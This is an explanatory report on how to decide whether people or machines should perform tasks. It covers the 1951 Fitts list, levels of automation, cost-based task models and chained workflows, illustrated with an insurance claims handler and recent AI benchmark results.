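# Reallocating Work Between People and Machines: How to Decide, and What the Evidence Shows

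## Tasks, jobs and the ways work moves between people and machines

Task allocation is the choice of whether a person or a machine performs each task. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, and economists study it because it affects wages and employment. Now that AI systems can read, write and operate a computer, managers of ordinary offices face the choice too. Reallocation changes an existing allocation by moving a task from a person to a machine or back.

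A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a paid invoice or a repaired pump. A job is a set of tasks assigned to one person. The number of tasks in a job depends on how finely one divides it, and can range from dozens to hundreds according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Workforce* (2025), a chapter of a report by the US National Academies. How finely one divides a job also affects which parts of it seem suitable for a machine. Someone who treats "handle the claim" as a single task may well conclude that no machine can be trusted with it, but splitting it into thirty tasks will reveal several that software already does.

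Some people use "reallocation" more narrowly. MIT Sloan's *What is task reallocation?* uses the word only for moving routine tasks to AI so that employees can concentrate on what they do better. This definition assumes a good outcome, but someone still has to decide what employees do with the freed hours.

### One job, taken apart

An insurance claims handler works out what an insurer should pay after a crash, a fire or an injury. About 356,000 people held the job in the United States in 2024. The Labor Department's description of the job, O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, lists 29 tasks, some of which overlap (three concern interviewing people). People in the job supplied the list in 2022, according to O*NET OnLine's *Updates*, so it shows the work roughly as it was before chatbots reached most offices. Six tasks cover most of the work.

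| Task | What it takes | A plausible allocation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter new claims, payments and reserves (money set aside for a claim) in the computer system | Copying facts accurately from one place to another | The machine alone |
| Examine the claim form and records to see whether the policy covers the loss | Reading a contract against a set of facts | The machine decides, and a person checks every refusal |
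| Review police reports, medical records and bills to work out liability | Reading long files and weighing accounts that conflict | The machine summarises and a person judges |
| Inspect damaged property and estimate the cost of repair | Going there, or working from photographs | A person on site, with software that drafts the estimate |
| Interview claimants, witnesses and doctors | Drawing facts out of people, some of them angry | A person, perhaps with a machine for routine statements |
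| Negotiate a settlement or recommend going to court | Bargaining, with authority to bind the insurer | A person |

The right-hand column is an illustration and does not describe any particular insurer. The top row is the safest guess, because OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms and updating customer records among the chores the model can take over. The bottom rows are more debatable. In the 2022 survey, 46% of handlers reported conflict situations every day, and 76% called dealing with customers extremely important. A machine may be able to hold such a conversation, but claimants may not accept it, and the insurer may not want a machine to commit its money.

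An insurer that hands the work in the top two rows to machines still needs people for the other four, though it may need fewer than before if the number of claims stays the same. In 2022, claims handlers already worked with software for detecting fraud, reviewing bills and estimating damage, and 41% of them described their job as moderately automated.

A forecast that treats a job as one block can be badly wrong, as happened with accounting. In 2017 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne put the probability of computerisation at 97% or higher for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. The National Academies report that US employment in that group of occupations grew by 19% over the next seven years. This is probably partly because software took over some tasks and left others. Chloe Xie of MIT Sloan and colleagues found that at firms that adopted AI-based accounting software,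 about 9% of accountants' time moved from data entry to work such as client communication and quality assurance. But growing demand for the service could explain the rise in employment just as well, and most of those seven years came before the current AI models. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their research, Lawrence Schmidt and colleagues found that a role's share of a company's staff tends to shrink when AI can perform most of its tasks, while hiring for the role may increase when AI can perform only a few.

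### Four ways a task can move

In a full transfer, the machine performs the task and nobody checks individual results, such as insurance payments, before they take effect. People still set the rules, sample the results afterwards and answer complaints. The machine can have a limit on what it pays, just as insurers have long let their claims handlers pay claims only up to a set amount and sent larger ones to someone senior.

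With machine assistance, a person still does the task but does it faster or better. The amount of help can change a great deal while the formal division of work stays the same. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training code run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because both groups had an assistant, the pilot measures the difference between the two assistants, not how either group would have done unaided.

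When a person checks the machine, the order of work is reversed, so that the machine produces the result and the person approves, corrects or rejects it. The person now has to notice what is wrong with something that already looks finished, though to an observer this looks the same as assistance. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom redesign that called for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was malformed and had no surface textures. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have passed it. To catch the fault, someone had to open the design software and inspect the geometry, which requires much of the skill needed to do the job.

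Work also comes back to people. Sometimes the whole task returns, because the machine's results were poorer than expected or cost more to check than they saved. More often single cases return, for example when the system fails on the morning after a storm or a claim resembles nothing the machine has handled before. The insurer then needs a fallback, a person who is able to do the task when the machine cannot. That ability tends to lapse, and an employee who is on the rota but has not read a policy in two years may no longer have it.

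These arrangements differ in how much of a task the machine does, which specialists call the level of automation. The scale runs from giving advice to acting without telling anyone. One job can contain several levels, as the claims handler's does.

### Better than whom?

People who argue about allocation often say that a machine "helps" or "is better" without saying what they are comparing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler working alone gets 80 coverage decisions in 100 right, the machine alone gets 90, and the two together get 86. This is augmentation, because the handler does better with the machine than without it. Synergy would require the pair to do better than either does alone, which here means at least 91. A vendor could truthfully advertise the six-point gain, even though the insurer would make fewer mistakes by using the machine alone. Augmentation is the relevant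 measure if the law requires a human signature on every refusal, and synergy is the relevant one if the insurer is free to remove the person.

The word "better" can mislead in a similar way. Whoever does a task faster or to a higher standard has the absolute advantage in it. The comparative advantage belongs to whoever is the better choice for the task after counting the other uses of their time. Suppose a senior handler reads policies a little more accurately than the machine and negotiates far better. She has the absolute advantage in both tasks, but each hour she spends reading is an hour she can't spend negotiating. The insurer may therefore do best to give the reading to the machine, which then has the comparative advantage in reading even though it reads less accurately. Likewise, a person who is worse than the machine at everything can still be the right choice for some tasks if the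 machine's time is scarce or expensive enough.

MIT Sloan's entry does not distinguish absolute from comparative advantage. Its definition directs people towards tasks they perform better than AI, which is absolute advantage, but it also quotes Schmidt, who wants their time to go "toward tasks where people have a comparative advantage". One rule can assign a task to a person while the other assigns it to AI.

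### Why the question keeps coming back

Deciding whether a person or a machine should do a task involves comparing how well each does it, and machine performance can change quickly. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, models had passed the specialists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several such cases and found that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level in one to two years, which is shorter than many service contracts and training programmes.

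The Remote Labor Index, the source of the bathroom example, is closer to paid work than exam questions are. AI systems carry out real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The best system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and on 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*; the Center for AI Safety now gives the second figure as 15.8%. The rate rose sixfold in under a year, but more than four projects in five still fell below the standard a client would accept. A project's length was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. The models could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took minutes to complete some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

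AI is further along in office work done entirely in documents and software than in physical work. By September 2026, the best model scored 75.5% on the test of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes a task; its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Performance on physical work started lower but has recently improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control systems on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

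Scores like these tend to overstate how well models do real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, they compare models with earlier models more than with people, and developers sometimes train for the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six leading models were tested on a research group's own everyday work, and none met the standard the group expects of its staff. The kinds of faults have also changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously hard literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was childish. The model made each fix in minutes but noticed none of the problems by itself. Mollick also points out that in most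 jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

An allocation of work can go wrong even when the machine doesn't change. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that might have taken over the grading of the Remote Labor Index, and tuned it on four earlier models until its overall pass rate matched the human rate of about 3%. On newer models, the judge was far more lenient than people were. Human evaluators passed 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and the judge passed 17.9%; for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the figures were 8.33% and 18.8%. The newer models' work had become good enough that the judge passed projects people rejected. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it remains useful for tracking relative progress, but the center kept people as the graders.

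### How to decide

The literature contains six views on how to allocate work. Designers in the tradition of the Fitts list, a 1951 comparison of human and machine abilities, give each task to whichever does it better. Economists who model production as a set of tasks give it to whichever does it more cheaply. A third view is to decide case by case, using a rule for which cases go to a person. A fourth is to hand work over in stages, starting each stage only when evidence from the previous one supports it. The last two views limit the other four. One would keep enough work with people to maintain their skills, even if output falls, and the other would keep people in charge of what matters to them, however good the machine becomes. The disagreements depend on four questions that evidence can address: whether a person and a machine together perform better than either alone, whether people can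 still take over when the machine fails, what happened when organisations moved work to machines, and whether competition drives firms to automate too much.

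## Give each task to whichever does it better

The oldest view, and the one most people would reach on their own, is that each task should go to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. The best-known statement of it is in a plan for research on air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board wanted to know which human problems to study before engineers designed a new system for guiding aircraft. It funded a working group of ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, who spent the summer visiting control centres and manufacturers and then wrote a first draft in ten days.

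Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, had to guess what people in the system would be doing before they could plan research on them, so they outlined four possibilities. Machines might run everything, leaving people to build and repair them. Machines might run everything while people watched and stood ready to take over. People might perform certain critical functions and leave most of the work to semi-automatic equipment. Or people might stay in control, much as they were in 1951, with better displays and computers to help them.

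Fitts and colleagues argued against having people monitor machines. During long stretches of inactivity people get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without knowing what the traffic looked like just before it. They wanted to give people active, interesting tasks and have machines monitor them, for instance with equipment that stops a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked roughly this way, with people keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee overseeing the project, noted in the foreword that readers might dispute the point and that experiments could settle it.

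The same chapter contains the list for which people remember the report. It has six entries for people and five for machines.

| Better in 1951 | Ability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting faint light or sound | Overtaken; instruments can register single photons |
| People | Recognising patterns in sights and sounds | Mostly overtaken for faces, speech and images; robots still struggle in unfamiliar places |
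| People | Improvising when the procedure does not fit | Partly overtaken in computer work, much less in physical work |
| People | Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what matters | Mostly overtaken for anything in writing; people still hold what nobody wrote down |
| People | Reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule | Mostly overtaken; machine learning works this way |
| People | Exercising judgement | Disputed |
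| Machines | Responding fast, with strong and precise force | Holds |
| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine work | Holds for ordinary software; a language model may answer the same question in two ways |
| Machines | Holding information briefly, then erasing it | Holds |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Holds |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | Holds |

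Judgement is the hardest entry to score. Fitts and colleagues meant the ability to apply past experience to a situation that is similar but not identical, as a veteran controller does in a new kind of emergency. AI models now appear to do this in much office work, though the six that one research group tested on its own tasks fell short of the group's standard for staff.

Nearly all the movement has been from the human column to the machine column, partly because of how the list was made. The machine column records what engineers had already built by 1951 and the human column what they had not yet managed to build, so the human column could only shrink. Anyone who uses the list today to decide what people should keep doing is relying on a 75-year-old account of what engineers could build.

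Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later. Their first recommendation was more research to measure the relative abilities of people and machines. By 1962 Fitts thought that making a list had been a trap, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". But engineers went on using the list, often in altered form and often under the nickname MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) includes a version that compares people and machines on eight attributes, such as speed, consistency and memory.

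### From a list to a procedure

A designer can't decide what to do with a particular task from a list of general abilities alone, and such a list doesn't cover tasks that both people and machines can do or that neither can. In 1985 Harold Price, an American human-factors specialist, addressed this with a decision matrix. The designer marks each function on a chart, with human performance on one axis and machine performance on the other, each running from poor to excellent. If only the person or only the machine performs acceptably, the designer assigns the function to that one. If neither does, the designer has to change the system so that it no longer requires the function in that form. If both do, one may still be clearly preferable, or the difference may be so small that the designer can choose on other grounds, such as cost or what makes a sensible job.

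The matrix came out of work on nuclear control rooms. In *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, Price and Pulliam describe the procedure around it. The design team first identifies the functions that a machine must perform because the law requires it, the place is too dangerous or no person could react in time. It then identifies those that must stay with people, such as forming a strategy or deciding what an event means. The team does this for the whole system, then for its parts, and gives each remaining function to whichever is the better choice.

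Earlier methods stopped there, but Price and Pulliam treated the result as a hypothesis to be tested on a mock-up or, before one exists, against what psychologists know about human capacities. The team also has to consider whether an operator would accept the resulting job, which should be coherent and make the operator feel important. If the result fails on either count, the team goes back to an earlier step.

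Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, describe ten levels of sharing work between a person and a machine, whereas the list and the matrix make it easy to think of a function as belonging to one or the other. They worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles at a time when commercial divers in the North Sea were dying in alarming numbers and nobody could build a robot to replace them. Most of the practical options lay between a person steering a mechanical arm by hand and a vehicle working alone. Later writers usually reprint the scale in a condensed form. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an insurance claim.

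| Level | What the computer does | A claim that the policy may not cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The handler reads the policy and decides |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | It lists payment, part payment, refusal and a request for documents |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves part payment and refusal |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends refusal |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | It sends the refusal once the handler clicks |
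| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the refusal at five o'clock unless the handler stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It sends the refusal and copies in the handler |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It sends the refusal, which the handler can look up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | It sends the refusal and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | It sends the refusal and the handler has no part in it |

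The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the handler is busy. An unread refusal stays in the queue at level 5 but goes to the claimant at level 6.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information: acquiring it, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, because a single number can't describe a system that gathers information by itself and leaves the decision to a person.

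The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then tests the proposal against the primary criteria, which concern its effects on the person: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on), complacency (no longer checking) and loss of skill. Only a design that passes these is tested against the secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors do. Parasuraman and colleagues put the effects on the person first because automation, as they put it, changes human activity and does not merely supplant it.

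### One decision, taken through the four stages

In the invented scores used earlier, the machine alone correctly decides whether a policy covers a loss in 90 of 100 cases, and the claims handler alone does so in 80. The four-stage procedure leads to a different allocation from one based only on performance, which would give the machine the whole task.

Acquisition means collecting the policy, its amendments, the claim form and the photographs. Analysis means finding the clauses relevant to the loss and identifying missing or conflicting facts. Decision means choosing to pay or refuse, and action means releasing the money or sending the refusal letter. Suppose the designer starts with level 7 at every stage, so that the software does everything and informs the handler afterwards.

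Automating the acquisition stage does the handler little harm, because people learn little from fetching documents and the handler can see which ones the software opened. Automating analysis is riskier because a handler who reads only the software's summary can't see a clause it overlooked, so the designer adds the full policy and a list of the clauses that the software set aside. At the decision stage, level 7 automation does badly on most of the primary criteria. Workload falls, but the handler no longer knows the files and has to learn the case from the beginning when a claimant calls to contest a refusal.

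The designer moves claims that the software would refuse down to level 2, where it sets out the relevant clauses and the possible outcomes without recommending any. At level 5, a person would approve each refusal, but a handler who has seen the software be right nine times in ten will probably also approve the one that is wrong. If handlers receive only the claims that the software would not pay, they can guess what it would have recommended, so some plainly payable claims have to go into the same pile. Once the handler has decided, the software can send the letter at level 7 without affecting the decision.

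The secondary criteria now apply to the claims that the software pays without human approval. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a week, pays 700 and gets 35 of those wrong. At an average of $300 each, the errors cost $10,500 a week. Checking all 700 at 20 minutes each would take about 233 hours, or $14,000 at $60 an hour, so the software can stay at level 7, preferably with a limit on the size of a payment. If the average error cost $600, the weekly loss would be $21,000, and checking would pay for itself if the checkers caught at least two-thirds of the errors.

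The drawback of this result is that the other 300 claims go to handlers who are, on average, less accurate than the machine. With the clauses laid out in front of them, the handlers may do better, or they may wrongly refuse more people than the machine would have. Only a trial can show which. The criteria also have no weights, so two careful designers could disagree about how many extra errors to accept to prevent a given loss of skill.

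Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens in real ones. Cummings views the levels of automation more favorably because, in her view, they were never meant as rigid design rules and they gave engineers a language for comparing designs.

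Cummings prefers to sort tasks by the kind of thinking they need and by how uncertain the situation is, building on a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based work is a well-practised response to a visible error, such as holding an aircraft on its heading. Rule-based work means picking the right procedure and following it, and knowledge-based work means forming a plan when no procedure fits. Cummings adds expertise, which comes only from using knowledge under widely varying conditions.

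Skill-based work with reliable sensors and little uncertainty should go to the machine. Self-driving trucks in mines followed the same line so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, and programmers had to add some variation. Highly uncertain situations are at the other extreme, as when an airliner lost its engines in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River in New York. The captain judged the river a better choice than a nearby airport, while the flight computer calculated the best gliding speed and held the aircraft steady.

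AI models have since taken on much knowledge-based work, so the upper part of this scheme is now dated too. Uncertainty has held up better as a guide because it is a property of the situation, and a designer can look for it whatever current machines can do.

### Can people and machines be compared at all?

In 1963 the American psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in every version of the list but objected to comparing people with machines. To score both on one scale, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once a task is described that exactly, an engineer can usually build a machine to do it better, so a designer who keeps comparing will end up removing the person. Jordan saw people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible, and thought the designer should work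 out how each supports the other.

Fitts had made much the same point about exact description a year earlier. It used to reassure people, because it seemed to mean that they would keep any task nobody could describe. Machine learning has removed that reassurance, because a model can learn from examples to recognise a face or summarise a contract, even though nobody has written down how a person does it. Jordan's warning about where the comparison leads is therefore stronger now than in 1963, and the contrast between flexible people and inflexible machines is weaker.

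Robert Fuld, an engineer in the nuclear industry, objected in 1993 that designers do not allocate functions this way in practice. They usually start a new plant or aircraft from the design of an old one and automate a little more wherever they can. The division of work results from many separate decisions that nobody thinks of as allocation. Price and Pulliam had already found support for this. Their company searched the histories of recent US defence projects, whose rules required designers to allocate functions as a distinct step, and could not find one that had done so systematically for the whole system.

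The methods have not caught up since. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that much of the work published after 1983 is qualitative and descriptive. They suggest that the old comparison between people and machines may no longer have a role if more and more tasks suit either one. Reactor design adds another difficulty, because some safety functions now go to neither. In a typical large reactor the nuclear reaction slows as the core gets hotter, and some new designs rely on gravity or natural circulation for emergency cooling. People are still involved indirectly, since a maintenance worker who leaves the wrong valve closed can disable a cooling system that needs no operator.

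In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that a machine can simply substitute for a person in part of a job. They argued that handing a function to a machine changes the person's remaining work by adding tasks, such as setting up the machine, interpreting what it does and noticing when it is wrong. It also creates new ways to fail. The claims example shows this on a small scale, since automating the payments created the jobs of setting a payment limit and mixing the piles. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to stop asking who does what and to work on making automated systems good team players.

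Some of this new work can be measured. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, Johnson simulated an airliner's arrival under four divisions of labour between the pilot and the automation, from highly automated to mostly manual. The simulation separately counted the monitoring pilots do when the automation performs a function for which they remain responsible. That monitoring would be unnecessary if the same party performed the function and was responsible for it.

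The substitution objection is the most damaging of the three, and the four-stage procedure partly accommodates it by putting the effects on the person first. But an insurer can't use advice to build good team players to decide whether to buy the software. It still has to choose whether a person or the software reads the policies, even if that choice changes everyone else's work.

### How much of the list survives

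Sixty years after the list appeared, Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou of Delft University of Technology defended it by treating it as a scientific theory meant to explain the allocations designers have already made. They judged it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for their models: whether its assumptions are plausible, and whether it fits what is already known, is understandable, is simple, describes the observed cases and holds for new ones.

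The list does very well on simplicity. De Winter and Dodou argued that rival methods that model workload or switch tasks back and forth between people and machines are more precise but narrower in scope, and that some need elaborate calculations for simple tasks. The list also described the automation of its time fairly well. In aircraft and control rooms, machines collected the data and handled routine control, while people diagnosed faults and made plans. The main pattern it captures is that designers automate a function when a machine surpasses people at it, and de Winter and Dodou thought the list could leave out most other considerations and still capture that pattern.

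De Winter and Dodou's claim that the list holds for new cases is weaker. They acknowledged that computers had already passed people in some perception and reasoning, but argued that people in highly automated systems still do the pattern recognition, induction and improvisation. AI models have since taken over much of that work outside the physical world. The defence also answers a narrower question than the one a manager faces, because an accurate account of what designers usually do doesn't show that they were right to do it. Fuld wrote in 2000 that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method, and de Winter and Dodou largely agree.

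The list's column of machine strengths still holds. Comparing performance is also still useful, provided that someone measures the current machine on the actual task and measures again when the machine changes. The column of human strengths is of little use for deciding which tasks people should keep. The 1951 chapter's argument about monitoring has held up best, but most people who cite the list leave it out.

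### The leftover problem

If an organisation gives machines every task they do better, people are left with whatever remains, which nobody has designed to be a job. In a control room, that tends to mean watching equipment that nearly always works and stepping in on the rare occasions when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a well-known 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation".

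The work left to people is dull in a control room, but in an office it may be exhausting. Claims handlers already faced frequent conflict when they still had routine files to work on between angry telephone calls. If software takes the routine files, only the calls remain. Even if each task goes to whichever does it better, the resulting job may be one that few people can do well for long. The work left to people also keeps changing as the models improve.

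Price and Pulliam's check on whether an operator would accept the job is a partial remedy, because a designer can use it to give some tasks back to people even when a machine does them slightly better. It works only if the team is willing to give up some performance to make the job acceptable, and the rule itself gives no reason to do that.

Part of the trouble is that designers apply the rule incompletely. They compare people and machines only on the tasks that existed before the machine arrived. Watching the machine is a new task, so they leave it out of the comparison, and it falls to the person because the person is still there. Fitts and colleagues did compare people and machines at watching, and they assigned the task to machines.

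## Give each task to whichever does it more cheaply

Economists compare what a finished unit costs when a person produces it and when a machine does, then give the task to whichever is cheaper. A firm that instead always picks the better performer may pay for quality it doesn't need, or tie up an expensive machine on work that someone would do for a few dollars. An insurer uses the same reasoning when it leaves small payments unchecked because checking them would cost more than the errors.

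### The task model

Economists usually describe this choice with the task model, in which production consists of many tasks and a firm can perform each one with labour or with capital, here meaning machines and software. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the model its modern form in 2003, while trying to explain how computers had changed American jobs. They separated routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, from tasks that people perform without being able to state the rules. As computing became cheaper, firms gave computers the routine tasks and kept people for the others.

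In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson call the obstacle to automating non-routine tasks Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we know more than we can tell". They think AI has arguably overcome it by learning from examples. Whether a task is routine is therefore a poorer guide to what a machine can do cheaply than it was in 2003, but a firm can still compare the costs of using a person and a machine.

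*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) contains a recent version of the model. It ranks tasks by how productive machines are at them, with machines doing every task on one side of a boundary and people doing the rest. As firms collect data, machines improve at every task. If more of one task can't easily make up for less of another, the boundary keeps moving into the human side, because machine-made output becomes cheaper relative to labour and it pays to use a machine for the next task.

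Technology also creates new tasks for people. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo accounted for this in work published in 2018 and 2019 by including new tasks in which people start out as the better choice. Aircraft, for example, created the need for aircraft crews. Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also warn that the people who gain are usually not the ones who were displaced, since displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

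People tend to do a new task first because nobody has yet built or trained a machine for it. How long they keep it depends on how fast machines catch up, and AI models have repeatedly caught up within a year or two.

### The rule in numbers

Suppose a worker earns $24 an hour and can make 10 units of A or 4 units of B an hour. A machine costs $80 an hour and can make 100 units of A or 8 of B. The machine is faster at both, so a rule based on performance would assign it both tasks.

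| Cost of one unit | Worker at $24 an hour | Machine at $80 an hour | Machine at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.40 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| B | $6.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |

At $80 an hour, the machine should make A and the worker should make B. The machine could make 12.5 units of A in the time it takes to make one unit of B, while the worker could make only 2.5. The worker therefore has the comparative advantage in B despite making it half as fast as the machine.

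The machine should do a task when it produces more per dollar than the worker does. Per hour, it makes ten times as much A as the worker and twice as much B. At $80 an hour, it costs 3.3 times the worker's wage, so it should do A but not B. If its price falls to $40, it costs only 1.7 times the wage and should do B as well. The worker can then keep B only by accepting less than $20 an hour.

Comparative advantage is a weak reason to expect that there will always be work for everyone, though people sometimes cite it as one. In the example, some wage will always make the worker the cheaper choice for B, but if the machine's price falls to $10 an hour, that wage is below $5. The price stays high only while machine time is scarce, and a supplier can usually add more machine time by buying more computers.

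The cost of a unit also has to include the new work the machine creates. If someone on $24 an hour spends five minutes checking each unit of A, that adds $2.00 and brings the machine's cost to $2.80. The worker makes a unit from scratch in six minutes, which costs $2.40. Although the machine is ten times as fast, it is cheaper only if each check takes less than four minutes.

### Paying for part of a task

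In the example, each task went entirely to people or entirely to machines. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate a system to pay for, which determines how much of the task people still do. Training an image classifier to be right most of the time takes a modest amount of data and computing, but each further gain in accuracy takes much more of both. A firm may therefore stop at a system that does part of the task, even though a better one could do all of it.

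Let W be the cost of the task when people do all of it, and δ the share of their time that a machine could in principle take over. At accuracy a, the system takes over a fraction r of that share and costs K(a). The firm looks for the accuracy that makes this sum smallest:

W × (1 − δr) + K(a)

Li and colleagues calculate r from how much uncertainty the system removes. A radiologist choosing among eight equally likely findings on a scan needs three yes-or-no decisions. A system that narrows the eight to two removes two of those decisions, so r is two-thirds.

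Suppose a hospital pays staff $100,000 a year to read scans, and they spend 60% of that time looking at the images. A system that narrows down the possible findings would save $40,000, so it is worth buying at $25,000. A system accurate enough to handle the images alone would save $60,000, but the hospital would lose money on it at $90,000. If ten hospitals shared the cost of the more accurate system, each would pay $9,000, and fully automating the image work would become the cheapest choice.

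Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks that depend partly on sight, such as a driver's inspection of a light truck. The error rates that a system would have to match came from a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations. For firms acting alone, automation was worth paying for in about 11% of the work, measured by pay, and most of it was partial automation. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass writes that computer-vision automation is attractive for work that accounts for less than 4% of all US pay. Krass also quotes Martin Fleming, one of Li's co-authors, calling partial automation "pervasive".

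Li and colleagues conclude that firms will often settle on partial automation in the long run, but their own results on scale give reason to doubt this. When one supplier serves every firm, the firms that adopt a system typically automate most of the task, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already sell language models to everyone at a price per use. The estimates also rest on a survey from late 2023, and they count a separate model for each part of a job, or about 20 models for the truck inspection. A general model that can judge the whole truck from photographs would change that calculation. Autor and Thompson point out that in chess and Go, teams of a person and a program beat either alone only briefly.

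### Steps that follow one another

Comparing people and machines one task at a time leaves out the time people spend reading what machines hand over. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a process as a series of steps that a firm must complete in order. When the machine does one step, a person checks the result and sends it back until it is right, so the expected human time is the length of a check divided by the machine's chance of success. The machine can also run several steps in a row, called a chain, with a check only at the end. This takes fewer checks, but the chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

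Suppose a claims handler needs ten minutes for each of three steps: pulling the facts out of a file, deciding which of two conflicting accounts to rely on, and drafting the decision. The machine gets the first and third steps right 90% of the time and the second half the time. A check takes six minutes, and if it finds an error, the machine repeats everything since the last check.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Handler's minutes |
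|---|---|---|
| Handler does all three steps | 10 + 10 + 10 | 30.0 |
| Machine does all three, with a check after each | 6/0.9 + 6/0.5 + 6/0.9 | 25.3 |
| Machine does the outer steps, handler the middle one | 6/0.9 + 10 + 6/0.9 | 23.3 |
| Machine does all three, with one check at the end | 6/(0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9) | 14.8 |

Considered alone, the middle step should go to the handler, who can do it in 10 minutes, while checking the machine's attempts takes 12. But if the handler does it, they have to check the machine's work twice, once before the step and once after. Giving the machine this step, even though it does it badly, saves more than eight minutes. In Demirer and colleagues' own example, the machine fails at the middle step seven times in ten. Chaining all three steps still takes only 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to whichever side takes less time on it.

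These figures depend on how long the check takes and how many faults it catches. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step, though they note that their argument survives a modest amount of extra checking time for each added step. In the claims example, the full chain loses its advantage over giving the handler the middle step if the final check takes nine and a half minutes. They also assume that the check catches every fault, but a handler reading a well-written decision can't easily see that the machine believed the wrong witness. If the handler misses one faulty result in ten, about 13% of the decisions that pass the check are wrong with the full chain, compared with about 2% when the handler does the middle step without mistakes. The time saved may still be worth the extra errors for small payments but probably isn't for refusals.

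The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. When the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand takes the least time, at 28 units. If the two suitable steps come one after the other, the firm can chain them, and the total falls to about 24. Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* reports the researchers' comparison of lecturing and tutoring, which involve similar tasks. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so several steps can run together, but a tutor responds to a student at every turn.

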